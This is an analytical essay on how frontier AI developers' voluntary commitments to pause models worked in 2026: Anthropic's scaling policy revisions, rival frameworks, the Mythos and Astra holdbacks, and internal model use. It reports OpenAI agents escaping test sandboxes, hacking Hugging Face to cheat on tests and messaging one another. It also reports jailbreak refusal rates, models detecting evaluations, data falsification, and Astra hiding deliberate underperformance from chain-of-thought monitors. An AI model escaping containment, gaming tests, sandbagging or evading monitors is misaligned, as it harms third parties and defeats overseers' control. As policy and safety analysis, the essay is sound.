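Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped the general promise to pause. It separates the measures the company plans to take whatever its rivals do from those it recommends for the whole industry. At the threshold for AI research, for example, the company's own plans include ambitious security research, complete logs of its AI development and systematic tests of its models' behaviour. It recommends that every developer go much further and make a strong argument that nobody could use or steal the models to cause a catastrophe, even with the backing of a leading state, and that neither the developer's staff nor the models themselves would cause one.

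Anthropic says its main reason is competition. If one developer stopped to build safeguards while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The company wrote that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

Williams and Freund describe the change as a new starting point. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards, which it could lower if its rivals were careless. Now it starts from weaker ones, which it promises to raise if its rivals are careful or far behind. The two approaches would give the same result if Anthropic knew exactly what its rivals were doing. When it doesn't know, it is more likely to go ahead under the new approach than under the old one.

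In place of the general promise, Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it grades publicly but does not treat as binding. It has done well on some of them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters in October 2026, nearly three months early, though it had been only moderately confident of succeeding. Public goals can evidently motivate a company even without a threat to stop its models, but Anthropic judged its own success, and meeting this goal did not require it to give up a release.

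### When Anthropic still promises to delay

Appendix A of version 3.0 describes three situations in which competitors' behaviour affects what Anthropic will do. Anthropic promises to delay in two of them, both involving "highly capable" models, meaning those past the threshold for AI research. Neither promise would apply to a model that crossed only the threshold for biological weapons, though Anthropic separately promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3.

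The appendix first covers the case in which Anthropic is in the lead, meaning that it has developed a highly capable model, or is about to, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon do so. Anthropic will then require a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, and will delay development and deployment as needed to get one. This commitment lasts only until Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead.

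That limit matters because Anthropic's lead shrinks while it delays. Suppose Anthropic is eight months ahead and considers any lead over three months significant. If it stops while its rivals continue at the same pace, the promise lapses after about five months, before safeguards that take nine months would be ready. A promise to halt until someone has dealt with the danger could not depend on the size of the lead.

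In the next case, competitors have strong safety measures. Anthropic will match or exceed their protection, and delay until it can, if it has "strong evidence" that every competitor with a highly capable model, or soon to have one, can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. A single careless rival is enough to remove this obligation, so the condition becomes harder to meet as more companies reach the frontier. Suppose, for illustration, that each rival had a 70% chance of giving such evidence, independently of the others. The chance that all of them would do so is 0.7³, or 34%, with three rivals and 17% with five.

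Finally, if a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it but does not promise to delay. The promise should help useful safeguards spread, particularly inexpensive ones.

These promises don't cover the situation that most worries people who doubt the optimist's argument, in which several developers are about equally advanced and at least one is careless. They also don't cover cases in which Anthropic can't tell how careful its rivals are. The company admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation applies and will have to use its judgement. Developers keep much of the relevant evidence secret, so Anthropic may often find that neither promise to delay applies.

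### Changes since February

In April, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that its threshold for AI research referred to the pace of AI progress, not the productivity of researchers, and that the company remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Version 3.2, later that month, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers. In May, version 3.3 changed the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons so that it depends on whether a model could replace the scarce specialists needed to make them.

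Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, keeps the three competitor situations unchanged. An introduction to them now adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. This is better than saying nothing, but a company can always pause work on its own product, and a promise to consider pausing does not require it to do so.

The same version contains a much more detailed threshold for AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles in a way that is plausibly caused by automated research and likely to lead to further acceleration. In Anthropic's example, if growth in computing power and efficiency amounts to a ninefold gain in a normal year, a year at double the pace would bring an 81-fold gain, because two years'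 growth would arrive in one.

Under this definition, AI could double the pace of research compared with a world without it and still not cross the threshold. If a chip shortage would have halved the rate of progress but automated research made up the difference, the overall rate would be unchanged and the threshold would not be met on this route. Anthropic says it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady pace might simply continue. It concedes that the idea has been hard to turn into a measurement.

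Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December 2026. By then it had decided that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a 10 November amendment to Anthropic's share prospectus, in which the company based this decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that this does not contradict the amendment.

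Meeting the threshold obliges Anthropic to stop only if the company also has clear evidence of a lead over OpenAI and everyone else, or strong evidence that all its close competitors have contained the risk. Under a rule like the one in version 2.2, Anthropic would next have checked whether the safeguards were ready.

Later that month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced safety measures at Anthropic that he presented as voluntary. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that they included a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model, and that no specific incident had prompted it. Anthropic can therefore hold back without being required to. But it chose the length of the delay, and it will judge whether it has made enough progress to resume.

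### How other developers word their promises

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of December 2023 was at least as strict on paper as Anthropic's policy. OpenAI would rate each model's risk with safeguards in place as low, medium, high or critical. It promised to deploy a model only if that risk was medium or lower, and to continue developing it only if the risk was high or lower.

In the April 2025 version, OpenAI based the levels on capability. A model with High capability needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one with Critical capability also needs them during development. OpenAI would halt further development at the Critical level until it had specified those safeguards. It also added a clause that lets it relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment,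 and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets thresholds called "critical capability levels". In the first version, from May 2024, the company planned to pause deployment or development, or take other precautions, if a model approached a threshold before the safeguards were ready. Under the February 2025 version, a model that has reached a threshold becomes generally available only after an internal governance body accepts the safety case. But Google DeepMind warned that it might follow the framework only if other developers adopted similar measures.

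Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, also from February 2025, is unusually clear that Meta would not release a high-risk model, and would stop developing a critical-risk one, until it had reduced the risk. But it calls a model critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If a rival's model already made the same attack possible, Meta's might fall below that threshold, so competitors can affect Meta's decision even without a separate exception for what they do.

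| Developer and version | If safeguards are not ready | Effect of rivals' behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Pause training and deployment | Exception for an extreme emergency |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Pause training and deployment | May lower safeguards if a rival reaches a threshold without equivalent ones |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | Delay only in two situations | Needs a clear lead, or strong safety at every close rival |
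| OpenAI, December 2023 | No deployment above medium risk, no further development above high | No exception for rivals |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No deployment at High capability; safeguards also needed during development at Critical | May relax requirements after a rival's high-risk release |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | No general release without an accepted safety case | Adoption may depend on others |
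| Meta, February 2025 | No release at high risk, no development at critical | Critical only if the model uniquely enables the harm |

By April 2025 all four companies had made their restraint depend in some way on other developers. OpenAI's exception was narrower than Anthropic's later approach because OpenAI kept its strict rule as the default and had to announce any departure from it. But OpenAI decides for itself whether the conditions for the exception are met, and several companies could each correctly judge that relaxing their own safeguards would add little to the total risk.

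### Whether Anthropic broke its promise

Williams and Freund thought Anthropic had three options. It could keep its promise and pause, falling behind if others carried on. It could keep the promise but use the exception, which would encourage it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and publish more about the risks. They prefer the third option, but expect it to make Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Losing the promise worries them less than it worries some critics, partly because they never thought a pause was likely.

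They also argue that Anthropic could have promised more without committing to a pause. For example, it could have guaranteed a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or required the board to approve any deployment above a set level of capability. Neither promise would depend on what a rival did. The argument about competition explains why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but not why it kept so few of the less demanding ones.

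The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is harsher, writing in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. The defence is that Anthropic had always allowed itself an exception, and a broad one since 2024. Williams and Freund accept this but say the company gave the impression that its commitment was binding and did not correct people who believed it was.

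Anthropic also didn't use its exception. It said it had not yet had to stop while careless rivals continued. It changed the rule before the rule became hard to follow, which was more open than waiting for a dangerous model and then inventing a reason to release it. But people who had trusted the promise never found out whether Anthropic would keep it. Two weeks before Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed the lower threshold for AI research, it reported that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross that threshold, but that it was getting harder to be confident of this. The old policy was therefore close to requiring action from Anthropic when the company replaced it.

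Criticism grew as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, declared in a statement published days before the stock market debut on 19 November that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. On the day of the debut, more than 100 protesters gathered outside the company's San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on using AI models to build more capable successors. The speakers included Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over safety concerns. Several prominent safety researchers had also broken with the company in recent months, and some of them argued that it had pushed the industry closer to self-improving AI.

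The protesters and researchers objected to Anthropic's part in speeding up AI, which is a broader complaint than a broken promise. Someone could agree with them and still doubt that only one developer pausing would make the world safer.

In his November essay, Amodei defends the company's strategy of a "race to the top", in which a leading developer shows that responsible practices are possible and others adopt them to compete for staff and customers. He says he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and that those companies then almost always take more interest in the practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this mechanism but thinks Anthropic also draws its rivals into a race towards superintelligence. He considers even Anthropic's standards far too low, so he doubts that spreading them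 makes up for this. Williams and Freund add that if other companies copy Anthropic's promises, they may also copy its decision to weaken them.

### What a voluntary promise adds

A promise to stop makes stopping more attractive because the developer would lose something by going ahead. Suppose a company would gain 10 units by releasing a model and lose 15 in trust by openly breaking its promise. It would keep the promise. But if it could change the promise first and lose only 6, it would do that and release the model, for a net gain of 4. The promise prevents the release only if the company would lose more than 10 units however it got out of it.

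Developers probably face less criticism if they rewrite a promise early, before critics have a particular dangerous model to point to. Anthropic's procedure makes rewriting somewhat harder. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company publishes the new text by the day it takes effect. Outsiders can therefore see what has changed, but they may have no time to object. A six-month waiting period, or a veto for an independent body, would make it harder for the company to change the rule to suit one approaching release.

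A published rule lets outsiders recognize a breach, but the developer can respond by loosening the rule. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days later than its policy required. It then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six, because short deadlines had led to rushed tests.

Voluntary promises have achieved the most before any halt was necessary. Anthropic built safeguards that it might otherwise have left until later, other companies wrote frameworks, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union drew on the same ideas. There is much less reason to expect a developer to keep a promise to stop when safeguards are a year away and a rival is a month behind. Amodei still writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but he names no threshold for that belief and nobody else to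 judge it. In the same essay, according to Ortutay, he asks for rules that would block the training or deployment of models past certain thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. Such rules would be much like the one Anthropic adopted in 2023, except that Anthropic could not rewrite them and its rivals would also have to follow them.

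## What developers did when a model looked too dangerous

Two frontier developers each held back a model in 2026 because it was too good at breaking into computer systems. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April and offered the public a Mythos-class model with more safeguards nine weeks later. OpenAI slowed its work on Astra in August and released it less than four weeks later. Each company decided for itself when it was safe to go ahead.

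### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's slowdown began with an accident in its own tests. In July 2026 the company was measuring how well several models could attack software. It ran the tests without many of its products' safeguards, in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers that were meant to have no internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how AI agents, models working through tasks by themselves, escaped the sandboxes. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research network and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they obtained some private data. Nobody had told them to do this. Many were stuck on very hard test problems and searched for the answers, sharing what they found with one another. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of this activity, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model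 that Astra was due to succeed, also took part.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own models were responsible.

OpenAI had seen earlier signs in late May, when one of its teams noticed some forbidden internet access and messages that agents had left for other agents. The first message dated from 12 May. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not know about the messages or understand their significance. Staff fixed the faults they had found, rebuilt the affected service and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents were exchanging messages again, and within days they were inside Hugging Face's systems. The alert that led OpenAI to the agents came on 19 July, 68 days after the first message.

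For most of that time, OpenAI had the evidence, but it had not reached the people who could act on it. OpenAI also resumed a dangerous activity after repairing only part of the fault. It later calculated that its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. At the time, it had monitors that read models' reasoning but was not running them on these tests.

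### From first doubt to release

After the incident, OpenAI quarantined the research model and stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. In the first week of August, an OpenAI engineer told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

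Astra had played no part in the incident, but its test results raised a second concern. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a broad goal. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

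On 18 August OpenAI disclosed the two-week pause and said that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company estimated that its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored (running models, as opposed to training them). That is a substantial amount, though much less than a fifth of all the company's computing.

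OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it classed Astra as Critical, its first model to reach that level, and said the model's safeguards were good enough for release. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations got it first and that paying subscribers and software developers would get it "in the coming days".

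OpenAI restarted the large run 21 days after 7 August, announced the release after 25 days, and released the model after 27. Under the earlier formula for a stopping rule, the required delay was about 25 days. OpenAI's own staff decided when to take each step.

None of these figures shows how long Astra was delayed, because OpenAI had not announced a launch date. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson said only that the release had been "delayed a certain number of weeks".

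It is also hard to tell which warning sign mattered more. The same spokesperson said that "everything was paused after Hugging Face", but two weeks earlier the company had told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to that incident, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The order of events suggests that the break-in led to the training pause and the test results led to the extra controls on Astra. It is unclear whether the test results would have been enough without a public embarrassment a few weeks earlier.

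### What stopped and what went on

OpenAI stopped some of its work completely, put some under tighter rules and left its existing products alone.

| Activity | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| The research model behind the incident | Quarantined it |
| Research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | Stopped them, then reviewed each before letting it resume |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Stopped it for two weeks |
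| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Held it until 28 August |
| Astra work that did not meet the new security rules | Stopped it until it complied |
| Some small experimental training runs | Still holding them on 1 September |
| Smaller training runs and safety tests | Continued them under stricter controls |
| Products already on sale | Continued them |

Nobody outside OpenAI could buy Astra until the company was satisfied with its safeguards, so for the public this was close to a halt. Inside the company, development slowed but continued wherever the new controls were in place, and OpenAI moved safety research into the secure environments first.

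OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 Sol on sale even though the model's agents had taken part in the break-in. It argued that customers used a better protected version. When it recreated the test conditions with ChatGPT's instructions and software added, the model's tendency to attack other systems fell more than a hundredfold. The distinction is reasonable, but it relies on a test that OpenAI designed after the break-in.

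OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*. Training started six days before Astra's release, so OpenAI did not wait to see how Astra behaved in public. This was apparently the large run that OpenAI had held back.

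### OpenAI's evidence that its safeguards were enough

OpenAI had to deal with the danger that attackers might use Astra as a weapon and the danger that Astra might break into systems without being asked.

To test the first, the company used jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber jailbreaks, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's technical account of the release, explains that attacker models had written these prompts to defeat earlier models. Sol was therefore bound to do badly, so the gap exaggerates the improvement. To check that Astra had not just learned to resist familiar attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training.

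Astra still complied with 8.5% of the prompts. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance (1 − 0.915¹⁰) of getting through at least once. In practice the attempts would not be independent, and the attacker would also face filters and account bans, which OpenAI had switched off for this test. The refusal figures alone therefore don't show how often the whole system would fail.

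OpenAI tested the whole system too. Its own searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with attacks, and it took measures against them. Four outside companies then looked for serious jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI also limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to vetted users. When asked to build a working demonstration of an attack on a software flaw, Astra completed 2.4% of requests with the standard safeguards and 92% for vetted users. OpenAI probably handled misuse by the general public better than any other danger.

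The evidence on the second danger is harder to interpret. OpenAI built a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, in which an agent stuck on a nearly impossible task could cheat by attacking a planted target. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the target in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. A few days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that this result did not show Astra would respect every limit in other situations.

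The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, gave Astra difficult security challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. The agents in the Hugging Face incident had also been working where OpenAI never meant them to have internet access. Astra often suspected that the institute's scenario was fake, so it might behave better in a real one. The same suspicion could also explain some of its good results in other tests.

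Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had the same difficulty. In one exercise, Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs, against 36% for Sol. But across Apollo's tests, at the highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned about half the time that it might be under evaluation. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

OpenAI also replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks with Astra. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as disabling monitoring or deleting data without permission, in 34 cases, compared with 73 for Sol. This is an improvement and a low rate, but Astra's users give it a very large number of tasks. At the same rate, a million tasks would produce about 630 flags.

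The most worrying result was that Astra could control what it wrote in its chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before acting and that OpenAI's monitors read, much better than Sol could. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide it, a monitor reading its reasoning caught less than 11% of its deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI wrote that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". Monitors that could also see the model's actions did much better against blatant attacks. In normal use, Astra broke fewer rules than Sol, and OpenAI gave this as its reason for releasing Astra anyway.

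A finding that a model behaves well is less reassuring when the model has become better at hiding bad behaviour, and OpenAI's confidence in Astra rested partly on monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, reported that Astra was harder to monitor, which was a new warning sign. But the framework's thresholds covered biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI research, so being harder to monitor did not by itself trigger a delay.

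### Anthropic's decision on Mythos Preview

Anthropic had faced a similar choice four months earlier. In its tests, Claude Mythos Preview found and exploited unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. This skill could help defenders repair software or criminals attack it. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not make the model generally available and would first give it to organisations that could use it to fix important software.

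Anthropic's safety policy did not require this restriction, as a footnote in the model's *System Card* (2026) states. The card also judges that catastrophic risk remained low under that policy. Anthropic could therefore have released the model without breaking its own rules, and the optimist can fairly cite the decision as restraint that went beyond a written promise. But because the restriction was not required by any rule, there was also no rule for when it should end.

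Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside organisations as launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and Google, one of Anthropic's main rivals. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model. Anthropic set a price for it and promised up to $100 million in free usage. The programmer Simon Willison supported the restriction the day it was announced, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

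Anthropic had said that wider access would depend on whether it could build good enough safeguards. On 9 June, 63 days after the announcement, it decided that it had. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes the two models Anthropic launched that day, which were the same underlying model with different protections. Claude Mythos 5, which had some safeguards lifted, went to a small group of defenders. Fable 5 went on general sale with filters that passed risky requests about hacking or biology to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

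This is a clever way to sell most of a model's abilities without the most dangerous ones. Ordinary users lose little, and someone whose request goes to Opus 4.8 gets help from a model that Anthropic considers unable to complete the most dangerous tasks. But Fable 5 still has the abilities that led Anthropic to hold back Mythos Preview, so public safety depends on how often the filters fail. The 63 days also gave defenders time to repair flaws, which would have been useful even if the filters later proved weak.

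Anthropic loosened those filters within three months. On 1 September, the day OpenAI announced Astra's release, Anthropic introduced updated models and said their filters would intervene 85% less often on medical and biological questions and, for some users, about 60% less often on cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* reports that customers had complained about refusals. If the filters only became more accurate, no protection was lost, but a count of interventions can't show how many real attacks now get through.

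Filters that are too strict also do harm. Forlini reports that Anthropic's models refused Hugging Face's requests for help while it was defending itself against OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face then turned to a Chinese open-weight model, one with public parameters that anyone can run.

### Who can force or end a halt

Several groups inside a developer can delay a model, but few can keep it stopped. Under the rules OpenAI introduced in August, its most serious monitoring alerts go to safety, security and research staff, who are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Fairly junior staff can therefore pause a single run immediately. OpenAI also promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

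The order is different for a release. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of staff, first makes a recommendation, and then the company's leaders decide. They approved Astra's safeguards based on an internal report, and the public saw a summary of it. Executives also make the decision at Anthropic. Safety staff at both companies can supply the evidence for a halt, but it will last only if the executives agree.

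A board can overrule or replace those executives. OpenAI's framework allows its board to reverse a deployment decision. In November 2023, the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but nearly all of the company's employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The dispute was about whether the directors could trust Altman, not about the danger of a particular model. It still suggests that directors would need the staff's support to halt a popular and valuable product.

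Executives also hear from investors and customers. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that some Anthropic investors wanted Amodei to tone down his warnings about AI, though another found them credible. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public while they made these decisions. OpenAI also regarded defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue, according to Forlini, so the cyber ability that made Astra dangerous was also part of its commercial value.

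### Employees who speak out or leave

Employees have power because frontier developers compete hard for a small number of skilled people. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training partly in response to such concerns.

Several senior people left OpenAI around the time of the Astra slowdown. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* names Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems; Joshua Achiam, chief futurist, who had led a team on the company's mission; Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams; and Chloé Bakalar, head of ethics, who had been there less than a year. Axios does not give their reasons, so the departures are only weak evidence of protest. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that even more researchers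 would have left if OpenAI had not paused. If he is right, keeping its staff was one of the company's reasons for pausing.

Jacob Coxon, who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in early September and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. In his view, OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as careful. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him and said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development.

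Two senior Anthropic researchers supported Coxon publicly and kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads the company's work on overseeing models, wrote that more senior employees tended to be more worried. He said companies carried on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

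These statements are evidence that self-preservation alone will not bring a halt. The people involved believe the technology may kill them, and some still work on it. Hubinger and Marks work on safety, and they may reasonably think they reduce the danger by staying. But the company also depends on researchers who make its models stronger, and those researchers can tell themselves that someone else would do the work if they left.

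Suppose a release is worth 10 units to a company, and each skilled researcher who leaves over it reduces that value by 0.2. The company would lose more than it gained only if more than 50 people left. Each would give up a salary and shares while having little effect alone, so they would need some confidence that others would follow. The open letter shows that many employees share the concern, but signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning.

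A resignation can also make a developer less likely to halt a model. It removes a worried person from the discussions about the next model, and if the most worried people leave first, those who remain will be more willing to go ahead. It may mainly benefit the public, because former staff can tell regulators, journalists and colleagues at other companies what they think the developer is getting wrong. No developer is known to have stopped a model because of Coxon's departure.

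### Whether restraint worked

There is a fairly strong case that restraint worked. Fortune reports that the August announcement was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety. The company moved staff to security work and accepted large monitoring costs. It slowed down even though Anthropic, its closest rival, had said four days earlier that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023, called the pause a positive sign. She argued that good pacing means allowing enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, whatever that turns out to be. On this view, a short delay is not a failure if the safeguards were ready.

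OpenAI also declared that Astra had crossed a threshold, even though it had an incentive to find that the model fell just short. It could have argued that Astra did fall short, because Irregular, a security company that tested the model, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges. But OpenAI's own experts had watched Astra break into a well-protected browser and operating system without their help, and the company accepted the more alarming result.

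On the less favourable reading, OpenAI released Astra within four weeks of finding that it had reached the highest danger level in OpenAI's framework. The company decided for itself that the safeguards were sufficient, and it went ahead although Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. By then the company had started training a stronger model. Axios summed up both companies' behaviour in August as "neither is stopping". Freedman, who thought OpenAI's effort was genuine, said that how long such efforts lasted would depend on market pressure and on how hard it was to verify alignment.

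The two readings are compatible because they concern different dangers. Better refusals, filters and restricted access were plausible safeguards against misuse by outsiders, and the delay gave OpenAI time to put them in place. OpenAI had much weaker safeguards against a model that might hide its intentions, and it released Astra without better ones. A developer may therefore delay a release to add safeguards it knows how to build, but still release a model when nobody knows how to build the safeguard it needs.

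A company also loses much less from a short wait than from a long one. Suppose the alternative to release in Carlsmith's decision rule is to wait until the model is safe. With the earlier invented figures (10 for a safe release, 4 for a dangerous one and 94 for the harm), releasing now is worth 10 − 100q, where q is the probability of danger. If the company would lose 1 unit by waiting a month, waiting is worth 9, and it will wait whenever it puts the danger above 1%. If the safeguards would take a year and the company would lose 8 units, waiting is worth 2, and it will release the model whenever it puts the danger below 8%. OpenAI and Anthropic both found safeguards they considered adequate within about nine weeks, so neither had to decide whether a model was dangerous enough to withhold for a year.

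## Using a dangerous model inside the company

A developer can keep using a model that it withholds from the public. Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview heavily while most customers had no access to it, according to the company's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published the day it announced the restriction. OpenAI also kept working with Astra under stricter rules before releasing it. Withholding a model therefore counts as a halt only if the developer also stops the dangerous use inside the company.

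### The case for keeping a model inside

Keeping a model inside the company greatly reduces the number of people who can misuse it. If one person in 100,000 would try to use a model for a serious attack, ten million customers would include about 100 such people, while the expected number among 5,000 employees would be 0.05. The company has also interviewed its employees and can dismiss them or call the police if they misuse the model.

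A developer can monitor its own staff's use of a model more closely than its customers' use, because customers expect privacy and run the model inside their own software. Inside the company, it can log every action, restrict the model's tools and shut the model down without breaking a contract. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published at the end of August 2026, that it had extended its monitoring to most internal use of its frontier models as agents and was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

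Internal use also gives researchers time to find and fix faults, some of which may appear only when a strong model does real work. According to jc-aiwiki, a personal wiki, Anthropic delayed staff use of Mythos Preview in agentic tools for 24 hours while a team ran about a dozen quick checks. The team tested whether the model would try to copy its own weights out of the company, and replayed a week of employees' real coding requests. One day is short, but a developer that found a serious problem could still withdraw the model before many people depended on it.

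### Why a developer would go on using it

A strong model is valuable to its developer even if nobody buys it, because it speeds up the developer's own research. The best documented example is Anthropic's "Model 2", which the company had no plans to release. Anthropic disclosed it on 14 August 2026 in the risk report discussed earlier. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* quotes the report as saying that staff used Model 2 and Mythos 5 "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data.

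*国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前"自曝"新模型与安全事故* (Lü Qian 吕倩, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, gives some of the report's figures. Claude models wrote the great majority of the code that Anthropic added to its products and systems. On a test made from 449 real research and engineering problems at the company, Model 2 scored 62.8%, Mythos Preview 54.8% and Mythos 5 50.3%. Anthropic estimated that a system able to replace its technical staff would score at least 85%. On a broader index of ability, Model 2 was only about 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, with a wide margin of error. Mowshowitz thinks this is about a month's progress, though he suspects the index understates the ability of a model built for internal work.

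Anthropic told Axios that it trains many exploratory models it doesn't intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of them. Mowshowitz considers several explanations plausible, including that the model was too specialised to sell, too dangerous, or too useful to competitors. Model 2 is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic withheld a model because it was dangerous, but much better evidence that a company can rely on its most capable model for months of work without ever selling it.

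Keeping a model private can increase a developer's lead. If two developers are at the same stage and one builds a model that makes its research 50% faster, keeping the model to itself lets it do nine months' work in six months and gain a three-month lead. If it sold access instead, its rival might become 30% faster and do 7.8 months' work in the same time, leaving a lead of only 1.2 months. This example ignores the revenue from sales. Frontier developers spend heavily on computing power, and one that gave up too much revenue would eventually fall behind, so withholding a model briefly or partially is easier to afford than withholding it permanently.

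Private use also attracts less attention. Customers can't complain about a model they have never used, and independent researchers can't test it. The public learned that Model 2 existed from the August report, which was already a month out of date by then. Even METR, with its wider access, had to leave most of its best evidence out of its November assessment. As a model becomes more useful for AI research, outsiders have more reason to want such evidence, but the company also has more reason to keep it secret.

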